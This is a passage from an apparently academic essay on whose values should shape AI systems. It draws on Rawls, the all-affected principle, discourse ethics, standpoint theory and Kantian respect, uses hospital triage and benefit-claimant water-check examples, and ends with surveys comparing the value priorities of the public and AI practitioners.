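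Human rights set a minimum standard but still leave a lot open. Gabriel describes a trade-off in which negative duties, such as not harming people, have wide support but give little guidance on what to aim for. Positive duties, such as ensuring people can get health care, give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat individuals, so it is less clear what they require of a company's model.

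At the hospital, a right to equal treatment rules out a model that gives one ethnic group lower scores than another for the same symptoms. It does not determine whether the managers should set the cutoff at 70 or 50, because both are compatible with any right that people widely accept.

### Principles that people accept for different reasons

John Rawls, a political philosopher, started from the observation that reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live and will go on doing so. Gabriel applies this to AI, arguing that even someone who had discovered the true moral theory could not convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone. Building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on those who disagreed, and could lead to domination.

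Rawls instead proposed an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on principles for a particular subject, each for their own reasons. At the hospital, a Catholic nurse and a utilitarian manager could agree that ability to pay should not affect anyone's place in the queue. The nurse believes every life is sacred, and the manager expects the rule to prevent the most suffering.

Suppose a patient also accepts the rule, but only because she is poor. Rawls (1987), in *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, calls an arrangement a mere modus vivendi if it rests only on self-interest or group interest, and he thinks such an arrangement cannot be stable. If the patient came into money, she would no longer have a reason to support the rule, though the nurse and the manager would still have theirs.

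It is doubtful whether AI ethics has such a consensus yet. Anna Jobin and colleagues, whose 2019 review Gabriel discusses, found that 84 documents on AI ethics converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But the largest share of the documents came from companies, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. The documents also differed substantially on what the principles meant and whom they applied to. People who favour fairness, for instance, may disagree about whether it covers only procedures or also who gains and who loses. Gabriel concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus may be premature.

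A more representative sample of documents might not fully solve the problem. The philosopher Gerald Gaus argued in *Reasonable pluralism and the domain of the political* that reasonable people agree on only a few, highly abstract political questions. If so, including more countries and more kinds of people would make the consensus fairer but probably also narrower and more abstract.

Gabriel also considers Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society or their own moral beliefs, so that nobody can favour themselves. Take the employer whose screening tool shortlists 45 of 100 suitable applicants and rejects all 40 who have spent years caring for a child or a parent. Someone behind the veil who knows only that she is a suitable applicant has a 60% chance of not being a carer, and non-carers have a 75%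 chance of being shortlisted, so her overall chance is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%. A tool that shortlisted 45 applicants but treated all 100 alike would give her the same chance.

She therefore has a reason to prefer equal treatment only if she cares about more than her average chance. She might, for example, refuse to accept a 40% risk of having no chance at all. Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil might oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out. That seems intuitively plausible. But the people behind the veil are imaginary, so a real person has to say how much risk they would accept.

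### The democratic mandate

In *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), John Nelson recommends starting from public values, the beliefs that nearly everyone in a political community shares and that already appear in its constitution, laws and court decisions. The policy scholar Barry Bozeman surveyed more than 2,000 US citizens and found that over 90% supported principles including freedom of speech, gender equality and physical safety, and over 80% supported privacy and access to health care. Nelson accepts that people disagree about what these values mean in particular cases, and thinks they should settle those disagreements through political negotiation, persuasion and deliberation.

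Gabriel gives several reasons for putting principles for AI to a vote. Voting may lead to better decisions, lets more people live under rules they have endorsed, and treats people as equals by giving each person one vote. It can also make a decision legitimate, because actively endorsing a principle binds people in a way that a good argument for it does not.

Elected legislatures have a mandate from voters that a project team or a panel of twelve patients lacks. They can also protect people who have no part in a project. In the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, the US Congress prohibited sharing explicit images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Under this law, a woman who appears in such an image is protected without having to persuade the developers or users of an image generator that her values count.

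But elected bodies rarely decide anything as specific as a cutoff of 70, and they can be hard on unpopular minorities. If one voter in twenty claims benefits, a party may win votes by promising to check claimants' water use, and Ruth's vote will not stop it. Children and many migrants cannot vote at all. A company may also train its model on the records of people in other countries, who had no part in electing the legislature that regulates it. (Discourse ethics and the all-affected principle both bear on whether such people should have a say.)

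A defender can answer that this is why a democracy also needs rights, which limit what a majority may do to Ruth. This is a good answer if the rights are specific enough to cover her water meter. Electorates can also be wrong about rights. Gabriel points out that people in the past accepted serious injustices, and warns against tying AI too closely to present morality.

### From "privacy" to a design rule

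A standard such as "privacy" is too vague to implement, whether it comes from a charter, a consensus or a parliament. In 2013, Van de Poel proposed the values hierarchy to make such standards more specific. Values are at the top, norms in the middle define what respecting a value means in a given context, and design requirements at the bottom are concrete enough for developers to implement. The team also has to decide what it takes each value to mean. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), an account of one of Van de Poel's lectures, proposes a separate level for this decision.

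People understand privacy, for example, in at least three ways. It can mean secrecy, so that other people should not know the information, or control, so that people should decide what they share, with whom and for what purpose. The third is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow only in ways that suit the setting. Most people, for instance, are happy for their doctor to have their medical data, but not for their employer to have it.

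For the triage model, these conceptions could lead to different rules about psychiatric history:

| Conception of privacy | Norm | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The hospital uses as little sensitive information as it can | Developers delete the psychiatric field before training |
| Control | Each patient decides whether the model may use their history | The system reads the field only if the patient has opted in, and patients can change their answer |
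| Contextual integrity | Information that patients gave for treatment serves only treatment | The model reads the field, but managers and insurers have no access to it |

Reading each row from right to left gives the reasons for a rule. The system records an opt-in to give patients control over their history, and they have that control to protect their privacy. Aizenberg and van den Hoven follow the same steps in their own example, where stakeholders take privacy to involve informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure. The system then implements consent through an opt-in and confidentiality through homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data while it is encrypted.

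The patient Marta ticked the box to keep psychiatric notes out because she wanted medical staff to believe her when she says something hurts. Secrecy would keep the notes out, and so would control if she didn't opt in, but under contextual integrity the model would use her history. None of the three rules ensures that staff will believe her, and a team that begins with the word "privacy" may never learn that this was her reason.

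### Who interprets the standard

The most serious objection to outside standards is that somebody has to interpret them at each step from general principle to design rule. Suppose that each of the three conceptions of privacy allows two norms, and each norm allows two design rules. The hospital can then choose the cheapest of twelve rules and truthfully say that it protects privacy. Its managers and developers would again be following their own values, but could cite a charter to justify them.

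One of Van de Poel's own examples shows that the same norm can lead to very different requirements. In the 2018 lecture, he went from animal welfare to the norm that a hen should have enough living space, and then to at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen. The Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, which reports on a talk he gave in December 2020, has the same value and nearly the same norm, but gives 1,100 square centimetres.

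A listener at the 2018 lecture asked whether designers who care about animal welfare should be designing battery cages at all. Van de Poel agreed the question was morally important but said his approach did not cover it. Similarly, a values hierarchy could help the municipality make its water-meter check more private without anyone asking whether it should check Ruth's water use at all.

Cociancig and Heuer, who regard the step from values to requirements as subjective, found that most published projects describe it only vaguely. Ethical theory does not remove the problem. Jacobs and Huldtgren report the criticism that people rank, specify and balance mid-level principles very differently in the same case. They would also let designers choose which theory to use, so the team would select the theory that is supposed to constrain it.

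Defenders of outside standards largely accept that interpretation is unavoidable. Aizenberg and van den Hoven say that the steps in the hierarchy are not deductive, and that what privacy requires in one context may be irrelevant in another. But a standard that is open to interpretation can still rule out many practices. If the hospital sold named psychiatric records to employers without asking the patients, it would violate their privacy whether the team interpreted privacy as secrecy, control or contextual integrity.

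They also argue that a written hierarchy makes the choices visible. Van de Poel suggested in his lecture that a team could use it to map people's opinions and find out where they disagree. Two patients who both want privacy may understand it differently, or they may differ only on how long the hospital should keep the data, which is much easier to resolve. If the team writes down why it chose a rule, outsiders can also hold it to account.

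Finally, others can help the team with the interpreting. Aizenberg and van den Hoven want the people a system affects to debate the norms and requirements with users, engineers and lawyers. Van de Poel thinks such a group could reach an overlapping consensus on the requirements even while it disagrees about the values. Marta and a developer might agree to hide the psychiatric field from the triage nurse, Marta because she wants the nurse to believe her and the developer because fewer people would see sensitive data. If they cannot agree, a court or regulator can rule on what the law requires.

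This reply answers the charge that outside standards are empty. It does less to settle whose values count, because the result still depends on who takes part and how much power they have. Van de Poel himself warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect marginalised people and future generations.

In his Amsterdam talk, he discussed this choice in connection with a scan car, which drives around the city checking for parking violations. Privacy could mean that people give informed consent to the data collection or, more strictly, that the car collects as little data as possible. The city could invite representatives of every interest group to work out the values together, which takes a lot of work. Or a smaller group could decide and keep a proper record of its reasons. The second option takes less work, and the record would let a driver check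 the group's reasoning, but only after the group had decided what privacy meant for her.

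## The case for the values of the people affected

A driver who reads the city's reasons for photographing her car can learn what officials took privacy to mean, but only after they have decided. Those who put the values of the people affected first want the city to involve her earlier. They have at least four arguments for this, and depending on which is right, the city owes her a vote, a justification, a chance to tell officials what she knows, or a veto.

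The municipality that wants to check benefit claimants' water use is a good test for all four, because the claimants supply the data and have little to gain from the result. Very low use might mean that a claimant lives somewhere else, and high use might mean that a partner has moved in. Suppose the municipality has 50,000 adult residents, and 2,000 of them, including Ruth, claim benefits.

### The all-affected principle

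The all-affected principle is that people should be able to influence collective decisions that affect them. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute much of its appeal to its simplicity. It descends from a maxim of Roman law that everyone must approve what touches everyone (cited in Warren 2017, *The All Affected Interests Principle*).

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, base it on personal autonomy. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

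1. People should be able to direct their own lives.
2. Some decisions that shape a person's life are collective, so nobody can make them alone.
3. The closest a person can come to directing such a decision is to help make it.
4. So everyone whose interests a collective decision affects should have a say in it.

Political theorists mostly use the principle to work out who should vote in a state. In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini describes its two main rivals. One would give a say to everyone subjected to a decision, and the other to everyone who shares national, social or cultural ties. Neither fits data projects very well. If an American company trains a speech model on the recordings of a voice actor in Nairobi, she does not have to obey the company and does not share a nationality with its staff, but she may lose her work to the model.

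Applied to the water check, the principle favours a vote for the claimants and for the other residents, who help pay for the benefits. It does not show that the municipality must hold a vote. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, who wrote the principle's best-known modern defence in 2007, stresses in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) that it only identifies who should vote on matters that we settle by voting. Which matters to settle that way is a separate question, and it is important here because claimants who can vote only on how long officials keep the meter readings have no say on what bothers them. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, likewise distinguishes who is entitled to decide from which issues should be on the agenda.

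People may be able to have a say without a vote. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christiano and Bajaj give the example of acid rain that drifts from the United States into Canada. If Canada can negotiate fairly and effectively for less pollution or for compensation, Canadians arguably have their say without voting in American elections. A claimants' union could negotiate with the municipality in the same way if it had something to bargain with.

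### Discourse ethics

Ruth could lose a vote and still feel, with some justification, that nobody had given her a good reason for the check. The German philosopher Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, judges norms by the reasons for them. He holds that a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could accept it as participants in a practical discourse, meaning a joint argument about what to do.

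He starts from societies in which people no longer share a religion or a picture of the good life. Suppose they still want to settle moral conflicts by argument, without force and without merely striking a bargain. All they have in common is the practice of arguing. But Habermas thinks this practice has some content, because anyone who seriously tries to convince other people has to assume that

- the discussion excludes nobody who could make a relevant contribution;
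- everyone has an equal opportunity to contribute;
- the participants mean what they say;
- nobody is under pressure to agree, so that only the better reasons count.

Under these conditions, only reasons that give equal weight to everybody's interests and values can prevail. So a norm is valid when everyone concerned could freely and jointly accept the foreseeable effects on each person if everyone followed it. Habermas calls this common ground "rather meager". He also denies that the argument is circular, because the four assumptions are rules for arguing and not yet moral rules.

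The word "could" makes the test hypothetical. Lagerspetz (2015) therefore argues in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* that the test gives nobody a right to take part, and that it can cover future generations, who cannot vote. This is right about the wording, but Habermas doubts that anyone can carry out the test alone. He criticises Kant for assuming that each of us can imagine everyone else's situation, an assumption that fails when people's lives and outlooks differ enough. A project team that sits around a poster and guesses how people in debt would feel about a visit makes the same assumption.

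Municipal officials would have to defend a general rule to Ruth. The rule "We may check your water use because you live on public money" would also cover companies that receive subsidies and, in many countries, homeowners who get tax relief on their mortgages. If those companies and homeowners would refuse to let officials read their meters, the officials need a better reason or a different check. They would also need to give Ruth a safe way to disagree, which she doesn't have in a meeting chaired by the person who can stop her payments.

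Discourse ethics cannot make the officials act on the result. Habermas concedes that moral insight has only the weak force of good reasons, and other motives may outweigh it. Even if the municipality lost the argument, it could still buy the software.

### Standpoint theory

Apart from fairness to her, designers might listen to Ruth because she knows things they don't. This is the central claim of standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers of science developed from the 1970s and 1980s onwards, drawing partly on Marx's ideas about class.

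The argument has two main premises. The first is that a person's social position affects what they can easily find out. The second is that people in a subordinate position often have to understand the institutions that govern them as well as their own lives, because mistakes have serious consequences for them. Those in charge can manage without knowing much about the lives of the people they govern. If both premises are true, researchers who start from subordinate people's lives should catch errors that others miss. The philosopher Sandra Harding called the resulting standard "strong objectivity". In *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991), she argued that researchers should examine their own background assumptions as critically as their evidence, and that starting from marginalised lives helps them notice those assumptions.

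Ruth can think of several innocent reasons for a low meter reading. One of her neighbours showers at the care home where she works nights, and another spends half the week with his dying mother. Some people use very little water because they are afraid of the bill. A developer who treats anything under 30 litres a day as suspicious may not think of any of these. There is some evidence of this from real systems. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) cites a study by Stapleton and colleagues, which found that involving parents in designing a predictive child-welfare algorithm gave a richer understanding of where it might fall short.

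In a 2010 review of 25 years of the debate, Kristen Intemann explains that a group achieves a standpoint by thinking critically about how power shapes its situation. Ruth therefore does not have one merely because she claims benefits. Intemann rejects the caricature of the theory as the view that oppressed people are always right, and she locates the advantage more in research communities that include marginalised people than in any single person's insight. How often affected people see a system differently from its designers is an empirical question that surveys can partly answer.

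A person's knowledge gives others a reason to listen to them, but little reason to obey them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), argue that technical experts should gain influence by persuading people and deserve no extra formal power, because knowing how something works gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests. The same presumably applies to what Ruth knows from being poor. If the municipality interviewed her, removed half of its false alarms and then launched a more accurate check that she still detested, standpoint theory alone would give her no grounds for complaint.

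### The argument from respect

Kant held in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that we must never treat a person merely as a means. A bus passenger uses the driver as a means, but not merely as a means, because the driver has agreed to the job. Kant's example of a violation is a man who borrows money and falsely promises to repay it. The lender cannot agree to this, because the plan works only if the lender doesn't know about it.

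Applied to data, the argument is as follows:

1. It is wrong to treat people merely as means to an end.
2. Someone who uses people for an end they could reject, without giving them any chance to reject it, treats them merely as means.
3. Many data projects use people's records for ends that those people never hear about or cannot refuse.
4. So those projects wrong the people in the data, even if no harm follows.

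The conclusion does not depend on how well the system performs. If the water company passes on Ruth's readings without telling her, she has grounds for complaint even when the check clears her.

Asking people for permission to use their data is difficult. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, and describe participation in AI as a ladder. People must first be informed, then able to consent or refuse, and finally able to shape what happens. Many people contribute to AI systems simply by being online and are never informed, so they cannot consent.

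People must also be able to refuse without losing something they need. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with cases based on Helen Nissenbaum's work on privacy. A shopper who won't give an online store her card number can't buy the item, which seems reasonable. Someone who refuses a public health website's cookies may miss information he needs. A person in recovery who refuses a platform's data terms loses her support group. All three are free to refuse, but the consequences differ greatly. If Ruth would lose her benefits by refusing the water check, her veto is almost useless.

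Premise 2 is the easiest to challenge. A claimant who lives elsewhere and collects the money anyway would reject any check, yet investigating him hardly seems to treat him merely as a means. Kantians can plausibly answer that the test is whether a person could agree to a fair system of checks, whatever he wants today. But under that test a person's actual refusal is no longer a veto, and the argument becomes close to discourse ethics.

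The veto is more defensible if it covers only a person's own record, since one of the hospital's 200,000 past patients would surely stop the triage model if any of them could. When patients can withdraw only their own files, the hospital loses little from any single refusal and can still build the model from the rest. This protects Marta from having her file used without her agreement, but the finished model will still score her when she comes back, even if her file didn't help train it.

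### Four demands on one project

| Argument | What the municipality owes Ruth | When it may go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| All-affected principle | A say, usually a vote | Its side wins the vote |
| Discourse ethics | Reasons she could accept, and a chance to answer them | Nobody concerned has a good reason left to reject the rule |
| Standpoint theory | Serious attention to what she knows | It has learned from her and corrected its mistakes |
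| Respect | The power to refuse | She agrees, or it leaves her data out |

A municipality can try to meet several of these demands together, but they can conflict. If 1,900 of the 2,000 claimants vote for the check and Ruth refuses, she is subject to it under majority rule but exempt if each claimant has a veto. If she can give no reason for refusing, discourse ethics supports the municipality, while the argument from respect probably still supports her. So a team that says it is "putting affected people first" has not yet said which of these demands it will follow when they conflict.

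### Groups with a claim of their own

As presented so far, all four arguments support giving something to Ruth as an individual. But data can also harm a group, including members who never gave any. In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe from the Grand Canyon, gave blood to Arizona State University researchers, believing it was for work on diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's geographical origins, and the findings on origins contradicted the Havasupai's own account of where they come from. The university settled with the tribe in 2010 and returned the samples. Better consent forms would have helped the donors, but a finding about the tribe's origins concerns every member.

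The CARE principles for Indigenous data governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, respond to cases like this. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The drafters, including Stephanie Russo Carroll, meant the principles to complement the FAIR principles, which aim to make scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR makes data easier to share, and CARE adds the questions of who gains from the sharing and who may forbid it. Under "authority to control", an Indigenous people's own institutions govern data about its members, lands and culture, which is also a veto, but one the people holds collectively.

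This would be difficult to apply to the water check. Indigenous peoples have their own institutions and a recognised right to self-determination, whereas benefit claimants have no council and may have little in common besides a low income. Giving a group authority also doesn't settle what to do when a member disagrees with its leaders. CARE therefore works best as an addition to individual consent rather than as a replacement for it.

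In *Design Justice* (2020), Sasha Costanza-Chock goes further than consultation and asks who leads the design. The book opens at an airport security scanner. An officer presses a button for male or female, and the machine compares the passenger's body with a standard for that sex. Costanza-Chock, who is trans and nonbinary, can expect it to flag them whichever button the officer chooses. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the scanner may work well for most passengers, so tests on average users would not reveal a problem.

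The principles of the Design Justice Network, to which Costanza-Chock belongs, combine several of the arguments above. Under these principles, designers should put the people directly affected by the outcome at the centre, treat everyone as an expert on their own experience, and look for what already works in a community before building something new. For the water check, that would mean that claimants help decide whether there should be a check at all. If most wrong payments come from honest mistakes, claimants might well prefer that the municipality spend the money on simpler forms. Whether to have the check at all is the kind of question that Van de Poel's values hierarchy left out when a listener asked him about battery cages.

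Design justice is less helpful when the most affected people disagree. A hiring tool directly affects both the carers it rejects and the applicants who get interviews in their place, and a sincere design process guided by one group could produce a different tool from one guided by the other.

### Almost everyone is affected

Every version of the view needs a way to identify the affected people, which is difficult. Goodin's 2007 argument, as Lagerspetz reconstructs it, shows why. Suppose the municipality has €300,000 to spend on either the water check or debt advice. The check would change the lives of claimants, while the advice would change the lives of people in debt. If only those whom the decision actually affects had a say, nobody could pick the voters until the decision had been made. So both groups should take part, because the decision could affect either.

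But the money could also go to a playground, or to vaccines in another country. Goodin accepted the implication that nearly everyone alive should ideally have a vote on "virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He admitted this was impractical and suggested looking for the nearest workable arrangement. Lagerspetz replies that we were supposed to use the principle to decide where to draw the boundary, and now we can't. Christiano and Bajaj more bluntly call the principle "a conversation starter and a list of topics to be discussed".

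Goodin saw no harm in including too many people. He expected those with no interest in a matter to vote more or less at random, so that their votes would cancel out and the people with something at stake would decide. Lagerspetz finds this unrealistic, since people also vote out of prejudice or from "nosy" preferences about how others live. The water check supports his objection. If the 48,000 residents who do not claim benefits split only 53 to 47 in favour, their majority of 2,880 is enough to outvote all 2,000 claimants.

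Value sensitive design has a similar difficulty, because it counts anyone a system affects as an indirect stakeholder. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues test this definition with a tool that judges use in sentencing to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge is a stakeholder because she uses the tool. The owner of a for-profit prison is also a stakeholder, because he earns more if the tool predicts too much crime and judges send more people to prison. By this definition, the designers should value his perspective, which most people would find absurd.

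The definition can also leave out people who seem to belong, because it has no notion of legitimacy. The paper imagines a "divine alien legislator" whom the people of Earth have legitimately elected to make policy, but who lives light years away and is indifferent to what happens on Earth. The legislator never uses the tool and can't be affected by it, so it isn't a stakeholder under the definition, even though voters gave it the job of deciding. The example is deliberately far-fetched because one could always argue that the tool affects a human legislator a little, perhaps through her chances of re-election.

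Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues try two fixes. One is to count only people to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation. They stipulate that it has none to the prison owner beyond what it owes everyone, and point out that he is not a paying client. But if his company helped pay for the tool, he would have a contract and his perspective would count again. It is also not obvious that the system has an obligation to someone because they won an election. The other fix draws on critical race theory and gives priority to people from systemically marginalised groups, such as a defendant from a racial minority with an earlier conviction. This explains why the defendant comes before the prison owner, but not what to do if a crime victim from the same neighbourhood wants a stricter tool.

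A more promising approach is to limit which kinds of interest count. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) restricts the principle to people's essential interests in self-development and self-determination. Ruth's income and her privacy at home would qualify, but the prison owner's profits and a resident's curiosity about who sleeps at Ruth's flat would not. People will disagree about which interests are essential, but that is the right question to debate.

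### A say in proportion to stake

Brighouse and Fleurbaey treat being affected by a decision as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. They propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it, so someone with no stake gets no power and the only person with a stake gets all of it. A stake is how much the options affect a person's interests, in the broad sense of how well their life goes, so being upset is not enough to have one.

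They defend this partly by appealing to equal respect. Equal votes show respect when stakes are roughly equal, as in a general election, but when stakes are unequal, equal votes subject people to the will of others who hardly care. They also appeal to autonomy, because people have more control over their lives if they have more power over the decisions that matter most to them. Angell and Huseby illustrate this with three voters and three proposals, each of which matters immensely to a different voter and slightly to the other two. If the two less affected voters oppose each proposal, equal voting defeats all three. With weighted votes, all three pass, and everybody gets the result they care about most.

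Brighouse and Fleurbaey's third argument is a theorem. Let I(x) be how well a person's interests fare under option x, and let f be a function that makes a gain count for more the worse off the person is. When people choose between x and y, each person's vote has the weight |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|, the size of the difference the choice makes to them. If everyone votes for what serves their own interests, the option with the higher total of f(I) always wins. Officials who know the weights still need the vote, because a weight shows how much the choice matters to someone but not which option is better for them.

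Suppose the claimants are less resigned than Ruth and all 2,000 vote against the water check, while 60% of the other 48,000 residents vote for it. If every vote counts equally, the check passes by 28,800 to 21,200. Now suppose a scale measures how well each person's interests are met. The check would lower each claimant from 16 to 9 and move each of the other residents from 100 to about 102 or 98, depending on how they voted. A claimant's stake is then 3.5 times as large as another resident's. If votes are weighted by stake, the opponents have the equivalent of 19,200 + 7,000 = 26,200 votes, and the check still passes.

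If f is the square root, a claimant's loss becomes 4 − 3 = 1, and the change for another resident is about 0.1. Each claimant's vote now weighs ten times as much as another resident's, so the opponents have the equivalent of 39,200 votes and the check fails. The result changes at a weight of 4.8, even though nobody's opinion or circumstances have changed. It depends on how much priority the worse off should get, a question about justice that somebody has to answer before the voting starts.

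Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept this and want a theory of justice to determine how stakes are measured. Angell and Huseby would rather measure them only by how much a decision affects each person. Critics worry that the rich would then gain votes, since they own more things that decisions can affect. Angell and Huseby reply that a billionaire's interest in a large sum of money may be weaker than a poor community's interest in its way of life, and that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. They concede that some rich people would end up with more influence than some poor people.

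Goodin warns that people will overstate their stakes if doing so gains them votes. He prefers one vote each where an elected body handles many different matters, because someone with little at stake in one will have more at stake in another. He doubts that this works for a body with a single purpose, such as a water board. A data project is much more like a water board than a parliament. If the municipality later decides something that matters more to Ruth than to the taxpayers, she will have a say only if it asks her about that too.

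Exact weights probably can't be determined, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey do not insist on them. They want people with more at stake to have more power, and they count vetoes and the freedom to leave as forms of power alongside votes. A rough version might give Marta the final say on who reads her psychiatric notes, because the stake is mostly hers, and give claimants most of the seats on a panel that decides about the water check, with some for other residents. This also partly reconciles the veto with the vote, since a person's case for a veto is stronger the more a decision concerns her alone.

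### Unjust values and unpaid hours

People can have a great deal at stake and still want something unjust. The claimants might accept the water check on condition that officials start with migrants. If migrants are few, even a weighted vote among claimants could produce that result. The other arguments are less open to this problem. In a practical discourse the migrants are among those concerned and can reject the condition, and for Intemann a shared prejudice is not a standpoint. A veto over one's own data does not let anyone authorise action against somebody else. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that individual rights follow from their principle, since they protect matters in which one person has nearly all the stake, but no claimant has nearly all the stake in a check that also saves public money. Anyone who favours a vote therefore has good reason to keep a minimum set of rights that it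 cannot override, and to remember that adaptive preferences may lead people to vote away their own protection.

Some affected people cannot take part, such as small children, unconscious patients and the newcomer who will arrive at the emergency department in five years. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give these people's share of power to trustees, choosing whoever is most likely to take proper account of their interests. For the triage model, that might be a patients' organisation or a doctor from another hospital. Lagerspetz warns that people who cannot choose their representative are not really participating. That seems right, but they are still better off with a trustee than with no representative.

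Everyone else has to give up time to take part. If all 2,000 claimants spent three hours on the water check, that would be 6,000 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. Relying on volunteers would take less time overall but may distort the result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that abstention can sometimes help, because a 40% minority with high stakes will win if enough of the less interested majority stays at home. If everyone in the minority voted, just over a third of the majority would have to stay at home. But this works only if the people with the most at stake turn up, and claimants with two jobs or a sick parent are more likely to miss the meeting than a retired taxpayer with strong opinions.

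A smaller panel reduces the burden. Twelve claimants who meet six times for three hours would spend 216 hours in total, and the municipality could pay them, as it pays its own staff to attend. It would have to make sure that the fee did not count as undeclared income, or the panel members might be investigated for fraud.

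## Whether project teams and affected people hold different values

If the municipality and its benefit claimants held the same values, paying twelve claimants to sit on a panel would still show them respect, but it probably wouldn't change the water check much. The practical case for asking affected people rests on their wanting something different from the project team. They can differ in at least four ways, which at the triage hospital might look like this:

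- The developers put fairness first and the patients put safety first, so they disagree about which values rank highest.
- Both want accuracy, but the developers mean a good average over all patients, while Marta means that nobody dismisses her chest pain. They disagree about what a shared value means.
- Both want the sickest to go first and mean the same by it, but the model gives low scores to people who rarely see a doctor. The system enacts a different value from the one that everyone intended.
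- Some patients want no score at all and would rather the hospital hired two more nurses. They disagree with the team about whether the project should exist.

A questionnaire can show that groups rank values differently, but if everyone ticks "accuracy", it won't show whether they mean different things by the word. Agreeing about values also won't correct a model that underrates people who have little data on record.

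### Which values rank highest

The best-known comparison, *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022), predates ChatGPT. The researchers surveyed 743 US residents, a sample matched to the census on traits such as age, race and income, along with 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data) and 175 AI practitioners. They analysed the answers of 516 residents, 607 crowdworkers and 140 practitioners after excluding anyone who failed more than one attention check.

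Participants first picked the five most important of 12 values: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability, privacy, autonomy, performance, inclusiveness, dignity, social good, sustainability and solidarity. They then rated some of these values in particular settings, such as a clinic that predicts disease from patients' records or a streaming service that recommends films. Finally, they chose between conflicting values, for example by deciding whether developers should collect less sensitive data if this makes the predictions less accurate.

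Among the US residents, 76% put safety in their top five, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Crowdworkers mostly agreed with them. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. On average, they also rated the values less important than the other groups did. A hospital team of such practitioners might work hard to equalize error rates across groups, while its patients might mainly want a model that works and doesn't endanger them.

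The groups were closer when they had to choose between values. All three put safety above autonomy and transparency, and most respondents put privacy above performance and fairness. They disagreed most when choosing between fairness and performance. The US residents split almost evenly, while practitioners leaned more towards fairness. Even on this choice, the setting affected answers more than the respondent's job did. After allowing for politics, age and other traits, asking about a clinic instead of a bank shifted answers towards performance about four times as far as being a practitioner shifted them towards fairness.

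Someone's group is also a poor guide to their views. Group, setting and personal traits together explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in how important people considered a value. Two practitioners could easily differ more from each other than the average practitioner does from the average member of the public.

Respondents who reported discrimination were no more likely than others to rate fairness as important or to put it above performance, although they put it above privacy more often. Political leaning was a better predictor of how respondents valued fairness. Liberal-leaning respondents were 10% more likely to choose fairness as a top value and 15.5% more likely to put it above performance. Among practitioners, 52% leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the representative sample. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this difference explains about 27% of the gap between the two groups'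 views of fairness.

This counts against a crude version of standpoint theory, though not against Intemann's, in which people reach a standpoint only by thinking critically about their situation. A more ordinary explanation is that someone who has experienced discrimination may still want a hospital's model to be accurate above all, because she expects its mistakes to harm her. The analysis also controlled for race, and Black respondents rated fairness as more important than white respondents did, so that control may have hidden some of the effect of discrimination.

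Hiring a more diverse team would probably help only a little, because the shortage of women and Black people among the practitioners explained only about 15% of their lower ratings. Of the original 175 practitioners, 156 answered an open call on Twitter and the rest came from mailing lists at one large technology company. People who volunteer for a survey like this may well care more about fairness than the average engineer.

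More recent surveys tend to ask about attitudes to AI rather than lists of values. In 2025, Loakman and Lin asked 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public whether companies may train models on copyrighted material without explicit consent, a question that directly concerns people in the data (*Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, 2026). Most people in both groups were against it, but 31% of practitioners were in favour, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin see a possible conflict of interest, since practitioners' careers may benefit from easy access to data. They recruited mostly through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

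A far larger survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), suggests a smaller gap. According to an early account in Tech Brew (2025), 25% of researchers in industry thought companies should be allowed to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the UK public. Academics' views were closer to the public's, and they were even more likely than the public to insist on the creator's explicit permission. Where researchers work may therefore matter as much as their expertise. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) found a similar divide within the field, with 60% of experts at universities having little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at companies.

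A team might ask a language model what the public values. Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Are We Aligned?*, gave language models the tasks that Jakesch and colleagues had given to people. They screened 23 models for consistency, used 15 in the main tasks and reported in depth on the eight most consistent, including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered each prompt 50 times.

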